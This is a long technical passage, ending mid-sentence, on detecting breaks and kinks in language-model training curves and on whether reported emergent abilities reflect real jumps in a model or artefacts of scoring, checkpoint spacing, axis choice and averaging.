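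With two changes, reaching an 80% success rate required an effect size of 5.0, even with 50 observations. That figure exaggerates the difficulty, because the success rate was already 78% at an effect size of 2.0, and 200 simulated series per setting are too few to distinguish 78% from 80%.

Li attributes the plateau of 70–80% to BIC's penalty on complexity, and concludes that BIC undercounts changes more often than it overcounts them. This is plausible for small changes but not for large ones. In a series of 20 points, modeling a shift of five standard deviations at the midpoint typically improves the fit by about 40 units, against a penalty of 6. BIC should almost never miss such a shift, yet the success rate never reached 80% at that length. Most of these errors were probably extra breaks, which is consistent with how searching over many positions tends to produce false steps.

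Serial correlation greatly reduced the success rate. With 18 observations, two changes and an effect size of 5.0, it fell from 75% with independent noise to 52% at a correlation of 0.3 and 35% at 0.6. Li recommends adding a permutation test, which shuffles the observations to see how often chance produces an equally good fit. But an ordinary shuffle destroys the serial correlation, so drift alone can make the result look significant. For checkpoints, a better comparison is simulated smooth curves with AR(1) noise.

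Power also depends on where the change occurs. In a series of 50 independent scores, a jump with only three checkpoints after it has to be about twice as large as one in the middle to improve the fit by the same amount. Changes of slope near the end are even harder to detect. Beaulieu and colleagues estimate that a warming surge that began in 1990 would have to raise the trend by 67% to be detectable in 2024, and one that began in 2015 would need to raise it by 133%. An ability that starts to improve just before training stops may therefore leave no detectable kink.

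A test can fail to detect a change that did occur. The climate scientist Richard Allan, commenting on the warming study for the Science Media Centre, argued that satellite and ocean measurements, which fluctuate less from year to year, already show a steady increase in the Earth's heating rate. A less noisy measure of a model's ability may likewise reveal a change that noise obscures in its benchmark score.

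### Uneven spacing

Checkpoint spacing can make similar transitions look different. Suppose each transition takes 10% of the training completed so far. One that begins at step 2,000 lasts 200 steps and usually fits between two of Pythia's checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart at that stage. One that begins at step 100,000 lasts 10,000 steps and spans ten of these intervals. BIC may favour a step for the early transition and a logistic for the late one, even though both have the same width relative to the training completed.

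Putting the logarithm of training steps on the horizontal axis, instead of the steps themselves, changes the shape of kinks and logistic curves. It doesn't affect how well a step function fits, because that depends only on the order of the checkpoints. A score that rises by the same amount with each doubling of training is straight on a logarithmic axis but bends sharply on an ordinary one, where a segmented line may place a kink. An analyst should choose the axis before looking for breaks and check whether the result holds on the other.

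AR(1) also needs an adjustment, because its usual form assumes the same correlation between neighbouring checkpoints however far apart they are. If the correlation is 0.6 between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, it should be 0.95 between checkpoints 100 steps apart. The exponent should therefore be the distance in training steps, not the number of checkpoints. With this adjustment, ten closely spaced checkpoints add little to the estimate of an average level, though they can still show the shape of a fast rise.

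*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* shows how much two methods of locating a break can disagree on the same unevenly spaced checkpoints. The researchers tracked how strongly a model preferred grammatical sentences in 67 categories. One method looked for the point where the averages before and after differed most, and the other looked for a change in the distribution of values. For one test of causative verbs, the first method placed the break at step 30,000 and the second at step 8,200. For one test of irregular plurals, the first placed it at step 350 and the second at step 6,850.

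The first method often chose points near the ends of the checkpoint sequence because it did not account for the extra noise in an average of only a few checkpoints. Both methods also ignored the number of training steps between checkpoints, so the densely sampled early stage had more influence than its duration warranted.

An interval would express the uncertainty about the break's location better than a single estimate. Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification*, calculate the smallest set of positions that together have a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the break. On a training curve, the analyst should convert that set into training steps, because two neighbouring gaps between checkpoints may cover three steps near the start of a Pythia run but 2,000 in later parts of it.

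If engineers kept the optimiser's internal state and the data order, they can restart training from the last checkpoint before the rise and save checkpoints more often. For example, if the original checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, they can repeat only those 1,000 steps and save a checkpoint every 50.

### Learning-rate decay

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Developers commonly raise it at the start of training and lower it towards the end. Lowering it can improve scores quickly, because large updates keep the weights moving around a good solution and smaller ones let them settle.

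A model with one weight $x$ and loss $\tfrac12hx^2$ shows the effect. Each update moves the weight by $-r(hx+\xi)$, where $r$ is the learning rate and $\xi$ is the random gradient error, with variance $v$, from sampling training examples. For small $r$, the weight eventually fluctuates around zero with variance of about $rv/(2h)$, so the average loss stays about $rv/4$ above its minimum. Halving the learning rate halves that excess. If the rate is constant until step 40,000 and then falls steadily to zero at step 50,000, the loss bends at about step 40,000 even though the model has gained no new capability.

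A benchmark score can bend in the same way. Suppose it was gaining 0.2 points every 1,000 steps, and the decay adds an extra five points over the last 10,000 steps. The slope rises to 0.7 points per 1,000 steps, and BIC may correctly report a kink. But the kink comes from the training schedule, so it is poor evidence of a sudden new ability.

The scatter probably shrinks too, which violates the assumption of constant noise. Heineman and colleagues estimate a benchmark's noise from the final checkpoints, and they found that this estimate correlates closely with variation over the whole run ($R^2=0.95$). But that correlation is across benchmarks, so it shows which ones are noisier without establishing that noise stays constant within a run. An estimate from the end may be too small for the middle, where it would make ordinary fluctuations look like breaks.

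The learning rate schedule can also affect the first checkpoints. Nishida and colleagues note that their learning rate was zero at the first step, so the checkpoints from steps 0 and 1 had identical weights. They left out the one from step 0. Counting both would have added an observation but no new information.

The best defence is to find the step where the decay began in the training log, put a kink there in every candidate curve, and then check whether another breakpoint still improves BIC. The known kink adds one parameter for its slope and none for its position. Analysts can treat changes in the training data or batch size the same way.

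Climate researchers use station records for a similar purpose. Li, Lund and Hewaarachchi (2015), in *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times*, give documented station moves and instrument changes a higher prior probability of causing a break, and find that this substantially improves detection. Ordinary BIC does not use such information. In a training run, a logged event makes a break at that point more believable, but the event may explain the break better than a spontaneous jump in ability does.

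## Whether the model jumped or only the score

A benchmark curve can bend because of a change in the training schedule or because of the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that scoring rules had produced many of the abilities that researchers called emergent, meaning abilities that appeared in large models and could not be predicted from smaller ones. If so, BIC can correctly detect a bend in the scores of a model that improved steadily.

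### How steady improvement becomes a late rise

The argument has four premises:

1. The loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. As an illustration, the paper uses a power law, $\ell(N)=(N/c)^{-a}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ and $a$ are positive constants.
2. The probability of the right token, $p=e^{-\ell}$, therefore rises smoothly too.
3. Exact match gives credit only if all $L$ tokens of an answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the score is about $p^L$.
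4. A small test cannot register a low score. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%.

A model can therefore get steadily better at each token while its exact-match score stays at zero and then climbs. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that tokens are not really independent. Counting wrong tokens instead gives about $L(1-p)$, where $L is the answer length in tokens and $p$ is the probability of getting each token right. This count changes linearly with $p$, without the late climb.

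| Accuracy per token | Exact match on 5 tokens | Exact match on 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

On 30-token answers, raising token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.81 adds 0.06 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 19 points. At a token accuracy of 0.80, a 100-question test would show no right answers 88% of the time. The test would need about 2,400 questions to have a 95% chance of showing at least one.

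Suppose token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.99 in equal steps over twenty checkpoints, and each exact-match score has noise with a standard deviation of two points. A straight line fitted to the noise-free 30-token scores leaves a squared error of about 2,730. Adding a kink where token accuracy is about 0.94 reduces this to about 130. This lowers $-2\ln\mathcal L$ by about 650, far more than the BIC penalty of 6.0 for the two extra parameters. The bend is gentle for 5-token answers, but a kink still lowers $-2\ln\mathcal L$ by about 21, so BIC selects one there too.

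Neither set of scores follows a straight line, as BIC correctly indicates. But the token accuracy that produces the scores is perfectly straight, so the bend is not evidence of a change inside the model. An analyst who knows the answer length can add the curve $(a+bt)^{30}$ to the candidates. It has only two parameters and fits the noise-free scores exactly, so there is no longer any reason to prefer a kink.

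The argument explains a late rise better than a fast one. Under the power law, exact match is

$$e^{-L(N/c)^{-a}}=e^{-\left(N/(cL^{1/a})\right)^{-a}}.$$

Longer answers have the same effect as a larger $c$. On the logarithmic axis normally used for model size, they shift the curve to the right without making it steeper. Whatever the answer's length, the loss per token has to fall by a factor of 22 to take exact match from 10% to 90%. That requires 22 times as many parameters if $a=1$, and about 480 times as many if $a=0.5$. For the score to rise rapidly on a logarithmic axis, therefore, either the loss on that task must also fall rapidly or too few models must have been tested to show the values in between.

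### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy appeared to jump when the answer had four or five digits. The improvement looked smooth when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

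This is good evidence that the smallest models had some of the ability, but weaker evidence that progress was steady, because there were only four models. Berti and colleagues object that the plots of the enlarged test put accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. They are right that the rise is still large, though a logarithmic plot can show that a low score was a useful warning of it.

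Schaeffer and colleagues used published results for BIG-bench. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules showed possible emergence by the breakthroughness measure. In the list that a researcher had annotated by hand, two rules, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of emergent abilities. Multiple-choice grade gives credit if the right option has the highest probability. The 92% would be easier to interpret with the share of all BIG-bench results that use those two rules. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

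According to Berti and colleagues, a result had to reach a breakthroughness cut-off of 100 to count. They point out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% reach only 8.5. The measure also depends on the number of models, so a fixed cut-off affects short and long series differently.

The number of comparisons is a problem for the claim that the model itself jumped. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules per task and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations. Some of these will look like jumps by chance, just as a search over many breakpoints can find a false step in noise.

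In the image experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the score rose abruptly. They got a similar effect by requiring a model to classify all three handwritten characters in a group correctly. These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create an apparent jump, but they do not show how often this happened in language models. The paper says explicitly that it does not rule out real emergent abilities.

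### Whether the smooth score measures the same ability

Replacing a steep score with a smooth one helps only if the new score still measures the ability in question. Token edit distance may not do this for arithmetic. In an example from Berti and colleagues, the correct sum is 9,724 and the model answers 2,724, which has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

On multiple-choice questions, the log-probability of the right answer can rise without the model getting any better at telling right options from wrong ones. Suppose a question has one right option and three wrong ones, and the probability the model gives to each rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The log-probability of the right answer has improved a lot, but its share of the four options' total probability is still 25%.

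Some of the researchers behind the original argument measured this effect in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. The share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer with the other options. The correlations were lower still when the score was accuracy.

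They also tried the Brier score, a continuous measure of the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, but it did not restore the lost correlation with compute. So a continuous score can still be hard to predict, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. This narrows the 2023 argument considerably, although a poor correlation with compute is not in itself evidence of a sudden change.

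The Brier score, where lower is better, can improve even without any gain in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four options that are equally often correct. A model that has learned nothing about the questions averages 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on option A, but 0.75 if it gives each option 25%.

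This affects one of the main tests from 2023, in which Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score. Du and colleagues think that only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on those tasks, in which case the smooth curve consisted mostly of smaller models learning to guess evenly. Their reading assumes that the published figures divide the Brier score by the number of options, which they infer because one of the values would otherwise be implausibly low.

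Some jumps cited as evidence of emergence under a continuous score were measured with scores that can themselves jump. Berti and colleagues cite one in French-to-English translation, measured with BLEU, which compares short runs of words in the model's translation with a reference translation. BLEU multiplies the match rates for runs of different lengths, so it can be zero if one of those rates is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues classify BLEU as discontinuous and show in simulations that it changes sharply when the error rate changes a little. The translation result therefore cannot show whether the model jumped or only the score.

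### When only the whole answer counts

Jason Wei, who compiled the list of emergent abilities, told Quanta Magazine that the earlier reports were sound because only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Similarly, a program with one fatal error does not run, however many of its tokens are correct. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about practical and policy decisions, where the score that matters may be inherently all-or-nothing.

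*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a paper on long tasks, shows how much this can matter. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) assumes that a task consists of separate steps and that a model performs each correctly with the same probability $p$. The longest task it completes at least half the time then has

$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. This gives about 7 steps at an accuracy of 90%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The last improvement adds less than one percentage point to step accuracy but makes the feasible task ten times as long. The formula leaves out the ability to notice and repair mistakes, which would make a wrong step less costly.

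An exact-match jump can still matter even if the scoring explains why it is so steep. The steep score is more useful to someone who wants to know when a model can write a working program, because it measures that directly. The smoother score helps with forecasting. If token accuracy is 0.90 and rising, we should expect 30-token exact match to rise too. But Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump or when. In practice, a forecaster needs a trend in the smooth score and a tested formula connecting that score to the one that matters.

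### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du and colleagues made the strongest early case that some sudden changes remain when scores are continuous. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on twelve benchmarks and plotted each score against pretraining loss. Points from all three models fell on nearly the same curve.

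Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks, but on the other four they stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Two of these four, MMLU and C-Eval, consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and the other two are English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The small-test explanation is unlikely for MMLU because, with 14,042 questions, the binomial standard error at 25% accuracy is less than 0.4 points.

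Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The change near 2.2 remained in both, once they counted only Brier scores below 0.75 as better than guessing. This is good evidence that the change on these two benchmarks is not purely a scoring artefact. They did not repeat the test on GSM8K, which they scored by exact match, so the late rise there could still come from requiring the whole answer to be right.

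Their result is a kink rather than a step. They describe the scores as climbing gradually once loss falls below the threshold, and define normalised performance as zero above a loss of $\eta$ and a smooth function of loss below it. But they did not compare a kinked curve with a smooth one, so a gradual bend near a loss of 2.2 may fit equally well.

Snell and colleagues fitted such a kink directly, to checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA models:

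$$\text{score}=A\max(E-\ell,0)+B.$$

Here $\ell$ is the pretraining loss, $B$ the floor, $A$ the slope below the threshold and $E$ the loss at which improvement begins. The formula is the continuous segmented line with its first slope fixed at zero. They also saw a late rise in a probability-based score on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice benchmark. However, they chose the formula because its corner gives a definite emergence point, and they note that earlier work had modelled performance well with an exponential function of loss, which has no corner.

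In their main experiment, they fine-tuned each checkpoint, meaning they gave it extra training on the task. The rise in score then began at a higher loss, and so in weaker models. With more fine-tuning data, it began at a still higher loss. The position of the kink therefore depends partly on how researchers prompt or fine-tune the model. If the score from a plain prompt shows a kink, the model may already have had part of the ability before that point, or at least have been easy to teach.

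### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly tried to find measures that cannot create a jump by themselves. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaces exact match with the largest loss on any single token of the answer. Like exact match, this measure depends on the token the model predicts worst, but it changes continuously. Models trained from different random seeds still formed separate successful and unsuccessful groups, so pass-or-fail scoring cannot be the only cause of the gap between them.

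Berti and colleagues cite similar evidence from Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. How much of the biographies the models learned changed abruptly with model size and with the share of biographies in the mixture. These transitions were visible in validation loss, a continuous measure. Berti and colleagues also report contrary evidence from Sun and Wang (2025), who found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 public models. But those collections contain many model families with different designs and training data. If each family jumped at a different size, the pooled average would still be smooth.

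*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) presents simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, as an answer to the scoring argument. None of these measures tests the model's ability, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They all describe the words the model produces, so one change in its text could move them together.

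The theoretical paper *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) predicts that jumps under exact match become gradual under a continuous score. It proposes fitting the continuous score below the pass mark, using the fit to predict the model size at which the benchmark score will rise, and comparing the prediction with the result. A break in the continuous score would count against the explanation that the jump comes only from the scoring. The test is demanding because the prediction can fail, but it works only if the continuous score measures the ability being tested. The log-probability of the right option, for example, could look like smooth progress even while the model's answers were still no better than chance.

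*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a claimed jump should also appear with different subsets of questions and different prompts, and that researchers should intervene on the model to look for an internal mechanism. Barez and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that scoring rules explain some reported cases but not all, and that it remains open which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, so researchers should not assume either explanation by default when they see a new benchmark curve.

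### An early test by regression

O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, tried to replace judgement by eye with a rule. Their procedure, EmergentEval, fits a straight line to scores against model size and classifies an ability as emergent if the typical error of the fit exceeds 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured this error in two ways, as the mean absolute error and as the root-mean-square error.

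They tested four CodeGen models, with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters, on fixing bugs, translating code from Java to C# and describing code changes. Each task had 100 test cases. They scored the bug fixes and translations with exact match and with two measures that give partial credit, BLEU and a version of BLEU for code. They scored the descriptions with two variants of BLEU.

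They found no evidence of emergence. The typical error exceeded 0.10 in only two cases, both with the same prompt on a modified version of the bug-fixing task. In both, the largest model did much worse, writing comments where the test expected code.

The test was too weak to support a general conclusion. If the three smaller models score zero and the largest scores $J$, a straight line fitted to the four points has a mean absolute error of $0.12J$ and a root-mean-square error of $0.15J$. A jump from 0 to 65% would therefore pass both checks as ordinary growth, and a jump to 80% would pass the first. The line can fit the jump this closely because the largest model is so far from the others on the horizontal axis.

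The scores offered little to test in any case. Exact match was zero or close to it throughout, so the models had barely begun to solve the tasks by that standard. The researchers note that earlier reports of emergence involved models with tens of billions of parameters or more. Their partial-credit scores also belong to the BLEU family, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider sharp. The procedure cannot distinguish a step from a smooth curve, since both depart from a straight line. BIC would not have helped, because a segmented line with one kink has four parameters, as many as there were models, and would fit three zeros followed by a jump exactly.

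EmergentEval usefully applied the same rule to several scores for the same outputs. With dozens of checkpoints, an analyst could similarly fit the candidate curves to each score and compare the fits using BIC.

### What survives a change of scale

Some features of a curve do not depend on which continuous score the analyst chooses. Let $y$ be a score and $z=g(y)$ a rescaled version of it, where $g$ is continuous and strictly increasing.

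If the score steps from $y_-$ to $y_+$ with no values in between, the rescaled score steps from $g(y_-)$ to $g(y_+)$. These are different numbers, so the step remains. A continuous $g$ also cannot create a step in a score that had none.

**Kinks.** A smooth rescaling $g$ preserves a kink at a score of $y_0$ if $g'(y_0)$ is not zero. If the slope changes from $b_1$ to $b_2$ there, the rescaled slopes are $g'(y_0)\,b_1$ and $g'(y_0)\,b_2$, which still differ. A rescaling with a corner can create a kink. For example, subtracting the guessing score and setting negative results to zero can create one where the original score crosses the guessing score.

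The time a smooth rise takes, however, depends on the score. In the example with twenty checkpoints, token accuracy takes 15.2 of the 19 gaps between checkpoints to cover the middle 80% of its rise. Exact match takes 14.8 gaps on 5 tokens and only 6.9 on 30 tokens, although all three scores describe the same model. A transition width therefore means little unless the analyst also names the score.

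The kink that BIC selected in the 30-token scores was a straight-line approximation to a bend, since $p^{30}$ curves smoothly everywhere. BIC would select a smooth candidate if there were enough checkpoints. When there are few, a steep rescaling can compress a gradual change into less than the gap between two checkpoints, and BIC will then tend to select a step.

These rules don't apply to pass/fail scores, which are not continuous. If a model answers with its most probable option, a small rise in the right option's probability can move it just above the most probable wrong one, and the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The average over many questions is smoother if this happens at different times for different questions.

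Rescaling also changes the noise. A scatter of two points in 30-token exact match corresponds to a scatter of about 0.1 points in token accuracy when that accuracy is 0.99, but roughly 40 points when it is 0.80. Scores near the floor therefore give almost no information about token accuracy, and the analyst has to score the tokens directly. BIC values from different scales are not directly comparable, because a transformation such as taking logarithms of the scores changes the likelihood of every curve. The analyst should compare all the curves on one scale, then repeat the comparison on another to check whether the same kind of curve has the best BIC.

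Benchmark scores rank models, but nothing establishes that going from 20% to 30% takes the same gain in capability as going from 80% to 90%. Statistical models that place many benchmarks on a common scale have the same problem, because the assumed S-curve determines the size of the intervals. No known scale measures capability in equal units, so a claim such as "capability growth doubled" depends on a choice of scale that the data can't justify. A claim about a named score, such as "the share of programs that ran rose from 20% to 80% within 1,000 steps", doesn't depend on that choice and may be all an evaluator needs.

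### Changing the horizontal axis

The same rules apply to the measure of training progress. Rescaling that axis with a continuous, increasing function preserves steps, and kinks are also preserved if the function is smooth with non-zero slope, but the widths of transitions change.

| Axis | Relation to training steps in one run | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Proportional while the batch size is constant | A change in batch size creates or removes a kink |
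| Logarithm of tokens | Smooth after the start | A steady gain on one axis bends on the other |
| Compute | Proportional to tokens | Models of different sizes follow different curves |
| Pretraining loss | Usually falls, with noise | A simultaneous jump in loss and score disappears |

Suppose a score gains 0.2 points for every billion tokens, and training uses one million tokens per step until step 20,000 and two million afterwards. The score is a straight line when plotted against tokens, but its slope doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 points per 1,000 steps when plotted against steps. BIC may then correctly select a model with a kink, even though the kink only reflects the change in batch size.

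Researchers commonly approximate training compute as $C\approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Within one run, $N$ is fixed, so switching from tokens to compute only changes the units. The choice matters more when comparing models of different sizes. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against compute instead of loss, the points from their three models no longer fell on one curve for most tasks.

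A threshold in loss can still become a threshold in size. Du and colleagues combine their kink at $\eta$ with a standard scaling law for models trained on the same number of tokens,

$$\ell(N)=\ell_\infty+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\ell_\infty$ is the lowest attainable loss and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The kink then appears at $N=N_0(\eta-\ell_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$. Because the law is smooth, a true kink on the loss axis remains one on the size axis.

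Plotting benchmark score against loss is useful for comparing checkpoints because, when developers lower the learning rate, both may improve together and the plot can stay straight. But this can also hide a real jump. Suppose a model improves suddenly between two checkpoints, so that its loss falls from 2.3 to 2.1 and its score rises from 30% to 50%. If the score normally rises ten points for every 0.1 reduction in loss, both checkpoints lie on the usual line with a gap between them. Plotting against loss therefore tests whether an ability improved faster than the model's general predictions did. Training steps or tokens are the better axis for testing whether the ability arrived suddenly.

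Loss values also depend on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens, so a threshold of 2.2 does not carry over to models trained on other data. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had equal loss but differed greatly in what they could do. Because loss fluctuates, plotting against it can also reorder neighbouring checkpoints, which can shift the fitted position of a step.

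## What averages over questions, skills and seeds conceal

A benchmark score is an average over questions, and researchers often average again over several benchmarks or repeated training runs. The averaged curve can have quite a different shape from the individual curves.

### One hundred small steps

Suppose a benchmark tests 100 skills with ten questions each. The model learns each skill in a single weight update, going from zero to ten correct answers on that skill's questions. If it learns one skill every 500 steps, the benchmark score rises from 0 to 100% over 50,000 steps. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the score rises by exactly two percentage points between checkpoints. A straight line fits these scores perfectly, so BIC doesn't favor adding a breakpoint.

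If the learning dates cluster in the middle of the run, the average follows an S-curve. For dates that follow a logistic distribution with a midpoint of 25,000 steps and a scale of 2,000 steps, the average climbs from 10% to 90% in about 8,800 steps and never gains more than about 12 points between neighbouring checkpoints. A logistic fit would recover that width correctly, but the width measures the spread of the learning dates rather than the time each skill took to learn, which was one step.

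The benchmark score would look the same if every skill had improved gradually along the S-curve, but scores for individual skills can distinguish gradual from sudden learning. Halfway through, sudden learning leaves half the skills at 100% and half at zero, a standard deviation of 50 points. If learning were gradual and the model had a 50% chance on every question, scores on ten questions per skill would have a standard deviation of 16 points.

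### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this idea to explain why pretraining loss falls so smoothly. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, which it has either learned or not. It learns the most frequently used quanta first, and their frequencies follow a power law. The $k$-th quantum helps with a share of the text equal to

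$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose the loss on the relevant text is $b$ before the model learns a quantum and $a$ afterwards. After $n$ quanta, the average loss is

$$L_n=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k\approx a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The excess loss over $a$ is a power law in $n$, even though each quantum is learned all at once. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size, so the excess loss falls with model size at exponent $\alpha$. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, the $n$-th quantum takes $n^{\alpha+1}$ times as long to learn as the first, so the excess loss falls with training steps at the smaller exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

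With $\alpha=0.4$, the first quantum helps with 32% of the text and the hundredth with 0.05%. The hundredth takes about 630 times as long to learn as the first, and its effect on the average loss would be hard to see. The drops in loss from the first few quanta should still be visible, so the model predicts a smooth curve only after the early part of training.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on 500 artificial subtasks. In each, a small network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits, hidden among 100, contained an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but they had built its main assumptions into the data.

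The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss fell at one size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute with loss curves, because enough small steps can look like any gradual improvement. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, which repeated runs at each size would help to settle.

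They also tried to find the quanta directly, and the result roughly matched the theory. They grouped tokens on which the model's weights had similar gradients, meaning that similar weight changes would improve the predictions. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08 from the loss curve. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

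*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper also proposes the Domino model, which keeps discrete skills but changes the assumption about how long each takes to learn, and predicts that the two exponents are equal. So a mismatch in the exponents isn't necessarily evidence against discrete skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a scaling law by assuming that both model size and the amount of unique data limit the number of quanta, or discrete skills. A good fit to such a law would support its description of the average, but not necessarily its assumptions about individual skills, because different assumptions can lead to the same average.

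### Looking beneath the average

When researchers define the skills themselves, they can measure the difference directly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 parity tasks similar to those of Michaud and colleagues. The transition in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's. The network generally learned more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In another experiment, each task combined two parities. The loss on one such task dropped to a plateau when the network learned the first parity and dropped again when it learned the second, so even a single task can need more than one breakpoint.

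Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for skills without separating them beforehand. Their method, POLCA, splits the change in loss on each token into contributions from the different directions in which the model's weights move. It then groups tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. This can separate two skills that affect the same token.

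They tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of each digit but not the skill of carrying a one. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% for POLCA. POLCA has an advantage in this comparison because it groups the tokens separately along each direction, which gives it more chances to produce a good group. But a group along the second direction alone reached 90%, so the extra chances can hardly explain the whole improvement.

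The evidence that these skills arrived suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a breakthrough as hidden if the point of greatest acceleration falls, on average, after step 1,000, where the overall loss is nearly flat. By that rule, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had hidden breakthroughs and none of the ordinary loss groups did. However, the acceleration formula gives a breakpoint for every curve, even a smooth one. For the ordinary loss, that point tends to fall on a large early drop. A curve without such a drop could have its sharpest bend late in the run even if the skill improved gradually. Fitting both smooth and broken curves to each group would be a better test.

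### Opposite trends that cancel

An average can also seem to jump when its parts change gradually. In this invented example, half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each of the seven models is larger than the last by the same factor.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 56 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 56 | 24 | 40 |
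| 5 | 60 | 34 | 47 |
| 6 | 70 | 46 | 58 |
| 7 | 80 | 58 | 69 |

The average stays at 40 for the first four models and then rises by as much as 11 points from one model to the next. A forecaster who saw only those first four averages would expect no progress. But the separate scores had been changing all along, and scores on the hard questions began to improve at the fourth model.

When gains and losses cancel in an average, a later rise can be surprising, but cancellation cannot create a true step. An average of continuous curves is continuous, and it never climbs faster than the steepest of them. If all the curves are smooth, their average has no kink, though a model with a kink may still have the lowest BIC because it approximates the bend.

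Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report this pattern in 56 models from many families. For each question, they calculated $p$, the probability a model gave to the right option divided by the total it gave to all the options. The score is $-(p-1)^2$, so a perfect answer scores zero and an even guess among four options scores −0.56. They ranked the questions by their average score among the models below the emergence threshold, the amount of compute at which accuracy began to climb sharply.

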